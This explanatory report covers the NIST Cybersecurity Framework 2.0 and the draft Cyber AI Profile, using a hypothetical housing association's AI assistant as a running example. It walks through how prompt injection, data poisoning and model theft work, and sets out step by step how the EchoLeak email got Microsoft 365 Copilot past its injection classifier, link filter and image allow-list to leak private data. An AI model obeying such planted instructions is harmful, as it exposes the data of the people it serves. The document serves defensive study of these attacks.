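# Cybersecurity frameworks for AI: the NIST Cyber AI Profile and related standards

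## Security frameworks, profiles and what AI changes

A cybersecurity framework is a structured list of what an organisation should have in place to protect its computer systems, from knowing which machines it owns to restoring them after an attack. Organisations use these lists to find gaps in their defences, decide what to fix first, and describe their security to customers, insurers and regulators. One of the most widely used is the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST first published it in 2014 for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and released the current version, CSF 2.0, in February 2024 for organisations of every kind.

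Companies and governments now run AI systems alongside their ordinary software, and attackers use AI too. Standards bodies have mostly responded by adapting their existing frameworks. NIST's main effort is the Cyber AI Profile, a version of its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) for AI, issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025. Whether this approach works depends on how much of a framework built for ordinary software applies to trained models.

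### Outcomes, controls and tests

The CSF lists outcomes, which are conditions an organisation wants to achieve, such as each person and program having access only to what the work requires. A control is a specific safeguard that helps achieve an outcome, such as a system of job roles that gives a payroll clerk access to the payroll files and nothing else. A test checks whether the outcome has been achieved, for example by logging in as the clerk and trying to open the engineering files.

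Companies often have a security control, or pass a test of it, without achieving the outcome it is meant to produce. A company can install an access-control product and then, over years of urgent exceptions, leave half its staff with access to everything. A test can also miss a failure if the tester checks only the accounts of human staff and forgets the ones that backup programs use. When a company reports that it has access control, it is useful to ask whether anyone has tested it.

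NIST (2024) deliberately limits the CSF to outcomes and states that it "does not prescribe how outcomes should be achieved." This is meant to let a hospital and a bank in any country use the same list, and to let an executive without technical training read it. The list alone does not protect an organisation, which still needs safeguards to achieve each outcome. To find them, it follows Informative References, which link CSF outcomes to standards, guidelines or regulations that help achieve them. Many of these references lead to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. One outcome may need many controls, and one broad policy requirement may partly address many outcomes. NIST also publishes Implementation Examples, which are short suggested actions, and warns that they are neither complete nor a required minimum. The CSF does not include tests, so an organisation has to find them elsewhere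 or design its own.

### The parts of CSF 2.0

The outcomes are grouped into six Functions, which are divided into 22 Categories and then 106 Subcategories. Each Subcategory is a single desired outcome with a code. PR.AA-05, for example, belongs to the Function Protect (PR) and to its Category on identity management, authentication and access control (AA). Under PR.AA-05, an organisation sets access permissions in a policy, then enforces and reviews them. The permissions follow the principles of least privilege (nobody has more access than their job needs) and separation of duties (no one person can complete a sensitive transaction alone).

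| Function | Subject | Categories | Subcategories | One outcome, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, roles, policy, oversight, suppliers | 6 | 31 | GV.SC-04: the organisation knows its suppliers and ranks them by criticality |
| Identify | Assets, risks, improvements | 3 | 21 | ID.AM-02: it keeps inventories of its software, services and systems |
| Protect | Access, training, data, platforms, resilience | 5 | 22 | PR.DS-11: it makes, protects and tests backups |
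| Detect | Monitoring and analysis of suspicious events | 2 | 11 | DE.CM-01: it monitors its networks for signs of trouble |
| Respond | Managing, analysing, reporting and containing incidents | 4 | 13 | RS.MI-01: it contains incidents |
| Recover | Restoring systems and telling people about it | 2 | 8 | RC.RP-03: it checks backups for integrity before restoring from them |

Of the 106 outcomes, 52 fall under Govern and Identify, so nearly half concern making decisions and understanding risks more than putting protections in place. NIST warns that neither the order nor the size of the groups implies priority, and advises organisations to work on all six Functions at once. The codes have gaps (PR.DS-10 follows PR.DS-02) because NIST moved some outcomes when it revised version 1.1 and kept the old numbers.

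An organisation applies the list by writing Profiles. Its Current Profile records which outcomes it achieves now and how well, and its Target Profile records the outcomes it has chosen to aim for, in order of priority. NIST's definition of a Current Profile includes outcomes that an organisation is "achieving (or attempting to achieve)", so the Profile is a self-description and is evidence that an outcome has been achieved only if someone has tested it.

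Tiers describe how rigorously an organisation manages risk, from Partial (Tier 1) through Risk Informed and Repeatable to Adaptive (Tier 4). At Tier 1, for example, an organisation is mostly unaware of the risks its suppliers bring. At Tier 2 it knows about them but acts inconsistently. At Tier 3 it writes security requirements into its contracts, and at Tier 4 it monitors supplier risks in real time or close to it. Tiers rate management practices, so a well-run company can be at Tier 4 even if its main product has a serious flaw.

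### From gap to plan

A hypothetical housing association with 300 staff keeps tenants' records, including rent arrears and health details, in one of its systems. The association has recently added an AI assistant that reads tenants' emails, looks up their files and drafts replies.

NIST suggests five steps for using a Profile, and the association starts by fixing the scope: the records system and everything that connects to it, leaving out the payroll and the website. Next the IT manager gathers the policies, the list of accounts, the supplier contracts and the last audit. The manager then writes the two Profiles, picking the relevant outcomes and noting the present and the desired state of each. NIST offers a spreadsheet template that sets them side by side. The fourth step is to compare the columns and draw up a plan. Part of the result might look like this:

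| Outcome | Current Profile | Target Profile | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-02, software inventory | The list is two years old and omits the assistant | A complete list, with a review every quarter | Add missing systems within 30 days |
| PR.AA-05, access permissions | 120 accounts, the assistant's among them, can open every tenant's file; 14 belong to people who have left | Each account opens only the files its work requires | Close the 14 accounts this week; bring in role-based access within 90 days |
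| PR.DS-11, backups | Backups run nightly, but nobody has ever restored one | A trial restoration every quarter | First trial within 60 days |
| DE.CM-03, monitoring of staff activity and technology use | Nobody checks who opens which files | Staff review unusual access at any hour | Set an alert for bulk downloads; accept the remaining risk until the next budget |

The order of work depends on cost and risk. Closing the 14 unused accounts takes an afternoon and removes an easy route for attackers. Round-the-clock monitoring would cost more than the association can spend this year, so it records the remaining risk and accepts it. NIST lists acceptance as a legitimate response, alongside reducing, transferring or avoiding the risk. The fifth step is to carry out the plan and update the Profile. A careful manager will base the new PR.AA-05 entry on a test, such as logging in as a repairs clerk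 and trying to open an arrears file.

One entry is harder than it looks. The assistant may have to answer any tenant, so its work seems to require every file.

### Community Profiles

The association had to decide alone which of the 106 outcomes mattered most. A Community Profile lets organisations share that work. NIST defines it as a baseline of CSF outcomes for organisations with common interests and goals, usually for one sector, technology or type of threat. An organisation can start from it when writing its own Target Profile. *A Guide to Creating Community Profiles*, from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), describes a life cycle of planning, developing, using and maintaining one. In a workshop presentation, NCCoE (2024) listed expected benefits including a shared vocabulary, pooled expertise and a way to align requirements from several sources.

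NIST's 2022 ransomware profile, which uses the older CSF 1.1, shows what this adds. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The general framework already included backups. A backup on a second server on the same network is good enough against a failed disk but nearly useless against ransomware, which encrypts whatever it can reach. The profile therefore advises keeping backups offline. The outcome is the same, but the threat changes what counts as achieving it. The housing association's plan for PR.DS-11 would then include an offline copy.

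Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, which they present as a supplement to existing frameworks.

### What AI changes

In 2024 NIST wrote that the CSF's outcomes apply to AI systems as well as to every other technology. An organisation with an AI assistant, for example, still needs an inventory, limited access and a plan for incidents. But the controls and tests that people normally use to reach those outcomes are harder to apply to AI, because many of them assume that software does what its code specifies.

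Under outcome ID.RA-01, an organisation finds and records the vulnerabilities in its assets. For ordinary software, an analyst can do much of this by reading the code, because a programmer who wants the software to refuse a request writes a line that refuses it. A trained model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the training examples. Researchers can trace only parts of the way from those numbers to a given answer, so the analyst mostly has to probe the model from outside and infer its vulnerabilities. The training data also need protection, because whoever controls them can shape the model's behaviour. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, for example by approving any invoice that contains a certain rare phrase.

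A language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of text, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and any email the user asks about. Developers label the parts and train the model to give their own instructions priority, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in the model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers fixed most of this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the text can never act as a command, but language models lack that separation.

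A tenant could email the housing association and, in the last line, tell the assistant to include a neighbour's arrears in its reply. The assistant's account can open the neighbour's file, so it may send the figures. Nobody has stolen a password, and the access system has worked as the IT manager configured it. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority that an outsider tricks it into misusing. A dependable remedy outside the model is to limit the assistant's account to the sender's file while it answers an email. An injection can still succeed, but it exposes much less data. The least privilege outcome in PR.AA-05 still applies, but permissions based on job roles are too broad to achieve it here.

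Testing gets harder because outputs vary. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a safe answer on one run and an unsafe one on the next. If a single attempt at an attack works with probability $p$, then at least one of $n$ independent attempts works with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose each attempt at an attack is independent and succeeds with probability $p$ = 1%. A tester who tries the attack 20 times has about an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and may well report that the system is safe. An attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester would need roughly 300 trials without a successful attack to rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate of 1% or more. Real attackers also learn from each failure, so assuming independence probably understates their chances. A supplier can also replace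 the model behind a product at any time, which makes earlier test results out of date.

Developers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines and releasing a patch, but a flaw in an AI model's learned behaviour has no specific lines to rewrite. Further training can make the flaw rarer, though it may disturb other behaviour, and a filter on inputs or outputs catches only what its designers foresaw. Developers can still patch the web server, database and code libraries around the model, which are ordinary software.

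There is also a theoretical argument that defenders should not expect to finish securing AI systems. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable; the parallel in security would be that any fixed set of safeguards leaves some attack uncovered. NIST presents the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems, which is consistent with the CSF, whose steps are meant to repeat. A result of this kind does not indicate how common or costly the uncovered attacks will be, which organisations need to know when they budget for security.

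The other two basic attacks are evasion and model theft. In evasion, an attacker changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it. For example, a virus writer might add harmless code to a file until an AI detector lets it through. Model theft is obtaining a copy of a model without permission. A thief can copy the file that holds the model's weights, and the usual protections for stored data apply to that file. A thief can also query the model many times and train an imitation on its answers. This requires only a paying customer's access, so access control does little to prevent it, and the owner has to watch for unusual patterns of use.

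NIST maintains a common vocabulary for such attacks, which helps when two vendors promise protection against "prompt injection" but mean different things by it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The November draft builds on an older NIST series and is open for comment until 18 December 2026. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), it focuses on attacks on AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act towards a goal with limited human direction.

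NIST is working on the problems AI creates for both security outcomes and controls. The Cyber AI Profile prioritises the CSF's outcomes for organisations that use AI or face AI-enabled attacks. A companion project selects and adapts controls in sets that NIST calls control overlays.

### The AI Risk Management Framework and the new official vocabulary

The CSF is easy to confuse with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023. The AI RMF is broader, covering all aspects of an AI system's trustworthiness, including security, safety, reliability, fairness, privacy and transparency. If the housing association's assistant gives a tenant the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, no attacker is involved and the CSF offers little help, but the AI RMF covers the error. If the assistant leaks the neighbour's arrears, both frameworks apply. For security, as Megas and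 colleagues note, the AI RMF refers users to the CSF and to the older, similarly named NIST Risk Management Framework, which guides organisations in choosing controls for any information system.

The AI RMF has four Functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and 72 Subcategories. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of its successor, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), published on the industrial security site ISSSource, reports that the draft keeps all of these and that organisations already using version 1.0 will not need to change much. The draft puts new emphasis on generative AI and agents, ties the Functions more closely to the stages of an AI system's life, and clarifies who is responsible for what. NIST is taking comments until 8 February 2027.

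The "SI" in the title comes from The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts old rules, contracts and grants. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Until the law changes, SI means whatever US law already defines as AI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, therefore treats the order as a terminology problem for people who run compliance programmes.

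Official US titles now use both "AI" and "SI" (super intelligence), so anyone searching for US guidance has to try both terms. The Cyber AI Profile and AI RMF 1.0 came out before the order and keep their original titles, although NIST's project page for the Profile now calls it the Cyber SI Profile. Later documents use the new term from the start. For example, the full title of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, ends "in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". The agencies' "SI" can include systems as simple as a spam filter, whereas AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability in almost every field.

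## The NIST Cyber AI Profile and how to read it

NIST has been working on the Cyber AI Profile since early 2025 and has not finished it. In February 2025 it published a concept paper asking for views on a Community Profile for AI, and it discussed the replies at a public workshop in April. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*, a slide presentation, summarizes the feedback it received. Security chiefs were already busy with daily operations and wanted help setting priorities. People also wanted NIST to build on existing practices and point out what was new, rather than create another framework.

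In August and September 2025 NIST held three working sessions, one for each of the Profile's main subjects, and on 16 December it released the preliminary draft. Two of the draft's nine authors are from NIST and seven are from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. By the release date, according to NIST, more than 6,500 people had joined the community of interest, a group of outsiders who advise on the project. The public had 45 days to comment, during which NIST held a second workshop on 14 January 2026. NIST received 144 submissions containing more than 1,400 comments, over half of which were technical points about particular Subcategories. Three online sessions on the comments followed on 28 April, 5 May and 12 May 2026.

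NIST had planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments", although it already uses the "SI" wording that the White House ordered in September 2026. After the initial public draft, NIST's roadmap lists a third workshop, possibly a second public draft, and then the final version, but gives no dates. The December 2025 text is therefore the only full version so far. Organisations can already use it, but NIST warned in the draft that significant changes were possible.

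### Three subjects and 106 rows

Megas and colleagues kept all 106 CSF Subcategories and added no new ones. For each Subcategory they considered what AI changes in three subjects, which they call Focus Areas:

- **Secure** is about protecting an organisation's own AI systems, along with the data and suppliers those systems depend on.
- **Defend** is about using AI in security work, for example to sort through thousands of alerts.
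- **Thwart** is about resisting attacks that people carry out with AI, such as convincing fake emails written for one recipient.

The areas overlap. An AI tool that looks for intruders belongs under Defend, but it also belongs under Secure because it is itself an AI system that needs protection. An organisation that uses no AI still has to deal with Thwart, because its attackers may use AI.

The main part of the draft is six tables, one for each CSF Function, with a row for each Subcategory. The first column quotes the Subcategory's outcome from the CSF. The second gives general considerations, which apply to more than one Focus Area, and lists related controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. The Secure, Defend and Thwart Focus Areas each have a column, where each cell contains a proposed priority, considerations specific to AI, and references to outside guidance. Cells under Defend can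 also describe opportunities, which are ways AI might help achieve the outcome.

The priorities run from 1 to 3. Priority 1 (High) marks the outcomes that NIST considers most critical to a Focus Area and that an organisation should usually address soonest, followed by Priority 2 (Moderate). Priority 3 (Foundational) marks outcomes that are generally important but may be less urgent. NIST stresses that "Foundational" does not mean low priority and that organisations should consider every Subcategory. The priorities do not account for how hard an outcome is to achieve.

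The Cyber AI Profile calls its ranking "a subjective exercise" based on field observations, expert judgement or both. It gives no scoring method, so a reader who disagrees with a number has little to check it against. The Profile invites organisations to change the priorities or replace the scheme with their own.

In many cells, the Cyber AI Profile adds nothing about AI and says only that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Some of these cells still have a high priority, with a reason given. For example, GV.SC-07, on monitoring the risks that suppliers bring, has priority 1 under Secure. The only explanation is that these risks remain extremely important to consider, although the methods for handling them stay largely the same. Other cells have a low priority but give advice specific to AI. The Secure cell for ID.IM-04, on incident response plans, has priority 3 but lists several such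 steps, including cutting back a model's access to data and tools and restoring an earlier version of the model. Low-priority cells are therefore worth reading too, because they can contain some of the most useful advice about AI.

NIST deliberately left AI undefined so that the text would stay useful as the field changes. It applies the term in the broadest sense, with examples that range from language models and agents to search engines, fuzzy logic and A* search, a decades-old method for finding routes. This avoids arguments about which products count, but the same advice has to suit very different systems. Under GV.OC-05, for example, the Cyber AI Profile states that "AI output is unpredictable". That is true of a chatbot, but a route-finding program normally returns the same answer to the same question.

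The draft also assumes the reader already has a cybersecurity programme. The considerations cover only what AI adds, so an organisation with no backups and no list of its accounts would have to start with the CSF itself.

### One row in full: PR.AA-05

PR.AA-05 is the outcome on access permissions and least privilege. This is its row in the Profile, in paraphrase:

| Column | Priority | Content |
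|---|---|---|
| General considerations | none | Treat AI systems separately from other users of the network, with their own permissions and policies. Give an AI agent only the permissions its role needs. |
| Secure | 1 | AI systems can interact in complex and unpredictable ways, so they may need new policies on permissions. |
| Defend | 2 | Opportunity: AI can flag unusual logins that older rules might miss. Consideration: review the privileges of AI agents periodically, as for other privileged accounts. |
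| Thwart | 1 | Standard practices apply. Strong access policies help against AI-enabled attempts to obtain passwords and keys, for example by guessing at scale. |

The general advice would help the housing association, because its AI assistant would get its own permissions. But the assistant's role still seems to require access to every tenant's file, and nothing in the row suggests limiting that access to the sender's file while the assistant answers an email.

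The closest advice is in another row, PR.AA-02, which covers tying identities to credentials. The Cyber AI Profile states there that AI services "should be bound in context and time". An account that can open only one tenant's file, and only for the duration of one reply, would fit that description. The advice appears only under Defend, with priority 2. The Secure cell of the same row has priority 3 and no AI-specific advice. A manager trying to protect the assistant would naturally read the Secure column and miss this advice.

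The reasoning under Thwart is loose. Limiting what an account can do reduces the damage after an attacker guesses its password, but it doesn't stop the guessing. Guessing is mainly an authentication problem, and PR.AA-03, which covers authentication, has only priority 2 under Thwart.

The references vary in usefulness too. The general column lists twelve SP 800-53 controls, which NIST copied unchanged from its existing table linking that catalogue to the CSF. They include controls on wireless networks and mobile devices, and the list would be the same for a system without AI. The Focus Area columns point to newer material about AI. Under Secure, the references include a set of controls from the data company Databricks, entries from ATLAS (MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI and ways to reduce them), and documents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. From OWASP's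 list of ten risks for language models, the cell cites only the entry on supply chains, as most cells in the Secure column do. The list's entry on excessive agency, which covers AI systems with more permissions than they need, would suit this row much better.

### Where the priorities fall

In 24 of the 106 rows, the priorities range from 1 in one Focus Area to 3 in another. Three examples show why:

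| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart | Reason for the top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR.PS-02: the organisation maintains, replaces and removes software according to risk | 3 | 3 | 1 | AI-enabled attacks could target code that nobody has tested or maintained |
| PR.DS-10: it protects data while programs are using them | 1 | 1 | 3 | An AI system can leak any sensitive data it has access to |
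| GV.PO-01: it sets and enforces a security policy | 3 | 1 | 3 | The policy needs rules for defensive actions by AI, including human review |

PR.DS-10 ranks high under Secure because AI systems search for passages similar in meaning to the query. This makes it harder to control what comes back than with a conventional database query, which returns the fields a programmer specified. Attackers who use AI do not change this problem much, and PR.DS-10 has priority 3 under Thwart.

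PR.PS-02 is harder to use because its priority is 3 under Secure but 1 under Thwart. AI changes little about how an organisation installs updates, which explains the 3, but attackers with AI may find and exploit old flaws faster, which explains the 1. The housing association has one process for updating its software, so it cannot give the same update both priorities. The natural solution is to follow the highest priority that applies, which here is 1. However, the draft has no rule for combining the numbers, and commenters asked NIST to explain what the differences mean.

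A count of the priority 1 Subcategories gives this distribution:

| Function | All Subcategories | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Protect | 22 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Detect | 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Respond | 13 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 106 | 23 | 28 | 24 |

An organisation that takes one Focus Area at a time can use the priorities to cut the list of 106 Subcategories to about a quarter. The priorities help much less with all three areas together, because 48 Subcategories have priority 1 in at least one.

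Only six Subcategories have priority 1 in all three areas:

- ID.RA-01: finding and recording vulnerabilities
- ID.RA-03: identifying threats
- ID.RA-04: estimating how likely those threats are and what damage they could do
- PR.AT-01: training staff
- PR.PS-04: keeping logs
- RS.AN-03: working out what happened in an incident and why

These help an organisation understand what could go wrong and detect what has gone wrong, but none blocks an attack directly. This focus makes sense for AI because its failures are hard to predict.

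The only priority 1 in Recover is under Defend, for RC.RP-02, which covers choosing and carrying out recovery actions. The cell lists no AI-specific considerations, only the opportunity to use AI to work out which systems to restore first, track progress and draft updates. The 1 here seems to mark an attractive use for AI, whereas in the Secure and Thwart columns it marks something an organisation needs to do. NIST later acknowledged the ambiguity and noted that consistent priorities would have to be based on the considerations alone.

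### What commenters wanted and how NIST responded

Commenters found the priorities unclear. They asked for different names for the levels, an extra level, sharper definitions and an explanation of how NIST had chosen the numbers. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the April session lists four options: refine the three levels, add a fourth for work that must come first, replace the priorities with a scale of how much AI changes the usual practice, or drop the priorities, the option NIST prefers.

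NIST gives several reasons:

- A hospital, a shop and a power company use AI differently and have different priorities.
- An organisation that follows two Community Profiles might find that they rank the same outcome differently.
- AI changes quickly, so a ranking could soon date the document.
- A manager asking for money might find that the item in question has the lowest rank in a NIST publication, which would weaken the request.

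There is also precedent. NIST's Community Profiles for satellite networks and for positioning and timing services have no priorities.

The worry about budgets is a strong reason to drop the priorities, since readers could easily misread a label such as "Foundational" in that way. The argument about speed is weaker, because NIST also plans to publish the tables in a format it can easily update. Dropping the priorities would also disappoint the security chiefs who wanted help with them. Rating how much AI changes each practice looks like a better compromise, because NIST's experts probably know more about that than most readers do, while each organisation knows more about its own risks. Such ratings would also have made the advice under ID.IM-04 easier to find.

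Commenters also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Organisations differ on what is standard, and in regulated industries the phrase could seem to include legal requirements. Some thought it hid threats specific to AI, such as the theft of model weights or attacks through prompts. NIST defends the idea behind the phrase, giving the example that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. But it proposes replacing the phrase with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified."

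The new phrase is more accurate because it allows that the authors may have missed something. However, NIST's preferred definition still states that an organisation's existing security activities are sufficient for AI systems. An alternative definition would have reminded organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components, their outputs, and their connections to other systems. The housing association could use that reminder, because it left the assistant out of its software inventory and so may never have applied its ordinary safeguards to it.

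Commenters also complained about the format. The tables fill more than 70 of the draft's 98 numbered pages, in a PDF that readers cannot sort or filter. Commenters wanted a machine-readable version that they could cut down to the parts they need. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the 12 May session proposes publishing an Excel workbook beside the PDF, with one sheet showing all three Focus Areas side by side and a separate sheet for each area. This would suit both a security chief who wants an overview and a team that works only on, say, AI defence tools. NIST plans to release the workbook with the final version, so readers of the next draft may still have to use long tables.

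The workbook would make the Profile easier to search, but the Profile may also grow. Commenters wanted to know which duties fall to an AI system's developers, which to the organisation that deploys it and which to its users. For example, under PR.PS-01, NIST advises organisations to track a model's hyperparameters, the settings developers choose for training, such as the learning rate. An organisation that buys an AI assistant usually cannot do this, because only the supplier knows them. NIST prefers to add representative roles from its AI Risk Management Framework to the considerations: developers, deployers, governance staff and end users. It admits that giving every Subcategory a role could make the Profile more complicated and less flexible.

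Commenters also asked for more about supply chains and argued that training data deserve the same scrutiny as code. They disagreed about the AI bill of materials, an inventory of what goes into an AI system, like the component lists some software suppliers provide. Supporters thought it would help auditors trace where a model and its data came from. Opponents pointed out that the standards and tools for it are still immature. NIST prefers to include it, with a minimum list of contents, and to add a separate section on AI supply chains. Its first sketch of the list has 15 items, including the model's version, the sources of its training data and the instructions the developer gives it. NIST concedes that this work might distract from the Profile's main purpose.

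Commenters asked for more technical depth on AI agents. NIST devoted its 5 May session to agents and zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every request instead of trusting users and machines already inside it. NIST says it is strengthening both areas for the next draft.

People also wanted worked examples. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists use cases among the main themes of the January workshop, along with governance, consistent terms and the Profile's stability over time. Some commenters asked for an annotated case study of a real attack on an AI supply chain, which NIST considers outside the Profile's scope but useful for later work.

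The draft has no shorter edition for small organisations, but it lets them take one Focus Area at a time or start with the priority 1 Subcategories. The six Subcategories that have priority 1 in every Focus Area would make a reasonable first list for an organisation with a single IT manager. If NIST drops the priorities, the manager will have to make that selection alone by reading through 106 rows. A workbook with filters will not help much without priorities to filter by.

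### What the Profile standardises

The most settled part of the Profile is its checklist of outcomes, which comes directly from the CSF. A bank and its AI supplier can both look up PR.AA-05 and know they are discussing the same outcome. The names Secure, Defend and Thwart also help, because "AI security" can mean any of the three and people often misunderstand each other when they use the term.

The shared vocabulary is less complete, because the Profile does not define AI and the draft's glossary is an empty page that NIST intends to fill later. Two organisations could therefore both report an up-to-date inventory of their AI systems under ID.AM-02, even if only one of them counted its spam filter.

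NIST sets no thresholds in the Cyber AI Profile. It advises organisations to review the privileges of AI agents periodically and to update AI policies more often than other policies, but doesn't specify intervals. Under PR.PS-06, on secure software development, it recommends blocking the release of an AI defence tool if safety or quality drops, but doesn't say how large a drop should block a release. Some of this imprecision is unavoidable in a document for every sector, since a figure that suits a bank might be useless to a hospital. NIST leaves more specific safeguards to its control overlays.

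The Profile does not standardise tests either. The same row recommends testing AI tools with prompts and simulated attacks, but does not specify which attacks to try or how many times. One supplier might try a prompt injection 20 times and another 300 times, and both could report that they had tested for it, although the shorter test can easily miss a rare failure. Commenters suggested minimum standards for several items, including monitoring data, permissions for agents, and the checks a system must pass before it returns to service after an incident. None of the options NIST published in response includes such standards.

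NIST does not certify that an organisation follows the Profile, and it leaves each organisation to set its own priorities and choose how to achieve the outcomes. Suppose two housing associations each report that their AI assistant meets PR.AA-05. One lets the assistant open every file and reviews its account once a year, while the other limits the assistant to one tenant's file for each email. Both have a policy and enforce it, and both can argue that the assistant has only the access its role needs. To tell them apart, a tenant or an insurer would have to ask which files the assistant can open while it answers an email, and whether anyone has tried to make it open others.

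## Securing AI systems: the case of an assistant that leaked data

In 2025 security researchers showed that a single email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, disclose an employee's private data. The flaw, called EchoLeak, is a useful test of the Profile's Secure Focus Area because Microsoft already had several defences, including some of the kinds that NIST now recommends.

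### What NIST advises under Secure

The first job under Secure is to know what the organisation has. For ID.AM-02, the software inventory, Megas and colleagues point out that AI can be hard to spot in third-party products. The Defend cell in the same row, rather than the Secure cell, lists what to record: models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, with their connections and permissions.

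Under ID.AM-07, NIST advises organisations to track where their datasets came from, what conditions apply to their use, and how developers altered them for training. An unexplained change may be a sign of data poisoning. In GV.SC-01, on supply chains, NIST gives the origin of data the same weight as the origin of software and hardware. It also counts all input as part of the supply chain, including the text a model receives while in use, so a stranger's email is included if an assistant reads it.

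For suppliers in the usual sense, NIST recommends assessing their trustworthiness, the transparency of their data, and their training and evaluation methods before signing a contract (GV.SC-06), and monitoring the service afterwards (DE.CM-06).

PR.AA-01 suggests giving AI systems their own accounts so that the organisation can trace each action to the system that took it. PR.AA-05 and PR.IR-01 apply least privilege to files and networks. Some agents can write and run code, and NIST advises most organisations to restrict or isolate this ability, require approval for it, or forbid it (PR.PS-05).

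Logs should include settings that ordinary software lacks, such as the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm (PR.PS-04). NIST also suggests monitoring AI systems' inputs and outputs (DE.CM-09) and keeping their network traffic separate so that investigators can tell whether a person or an AI system started an event (DE.CM-01).

The last considerations deal with a corrupted model. Under PR.DS-11, an organisation keeps tested backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files. Recovery can be as simple as restoring data, but in the worst case the developer has to retrain the model completely (RC.RP-01). NIST warns under PR.IR-03 that earlier versions may have the same flaw, leaving no safe version to go back to.

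### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot answers questions from an employee's emails, files and other work data. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Those passages can come from an email sent from outside the company.

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished its patch in May and that Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Aim Security rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The researchers demonstrated a working attack, but according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks.

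Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak* (2025), describe how the attack got past one defence after another:

1. The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot. Microsoft ran a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections, but the email looked harmless enough to pass.
2. When Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, the model followed the instructions and put private data into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them.
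3. The data would still have stayed put until the employee clicked the link. Browsers load images automatically, however, and requesting an image sends its address to whoever hosts it. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but one of its own approved services could pass the request on to an outside server.

The third step made this a "zero-click" attack, because the employee did not have to click on anything. Copilot was a confused deputy, like the housing association's assistant.

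### What each outcome would have changed

Microsoft controlled the model, the filters and the list of approved sites. Its customers had no patch to install and could control little besides which data Copilot could reach. The table shows the likely effect of achieving each outcome, whether Microsoft or its customers were responsible for it.

| Outcome | Likely effect on EchoLeak | Reason |
|---|---|---|
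| ID.AM-02, software inventory | Revealed the risk in advance, at best | A list of connections would show that Copilot read both outside email and private files |
| ID.AM-07, data inventory and provenance | None | Nobody had tampered with the training data |
| GV.SC-01, supply chain programme | Prevented it, on a strict reading | Microsoft could have restricted what Copilot did with text from outsiders |
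| GV.SC-06, checks on suppliers | Little | Few customers would have rejected Microsoft, or known to ask about this flaw |
| PR.AA-01, separate identities | None | Copilot's identity was genuine |
| PR.AA-05, access permissions | Limited it | Copilot could disclose only what it could open |
| PR.IR-01, network protection | Prevented the zero-click version | A tighter list of approved sites would have stopped the image request, though not a click on the link |
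| PR.DS-10, data in use | Limited it | Keeping sensitive data away from Copilot leaves less to steal |
| PR.PS-04, logs | Revealed it afterwards | Records of retrieved text and answers would show what left |
| DE.CM-01, network monitoring | Probably none | The request came from the employee's browser and went to a Microsoft address |
| DE.CM-09, monitoring of AI systems | Revealed it, if the monitor was good enough | Microsoft's own checks on inputs and outputs both failed |
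| ID.RA-08, handling of reported vulnerabilities | Ended it | Aim Labs reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it |
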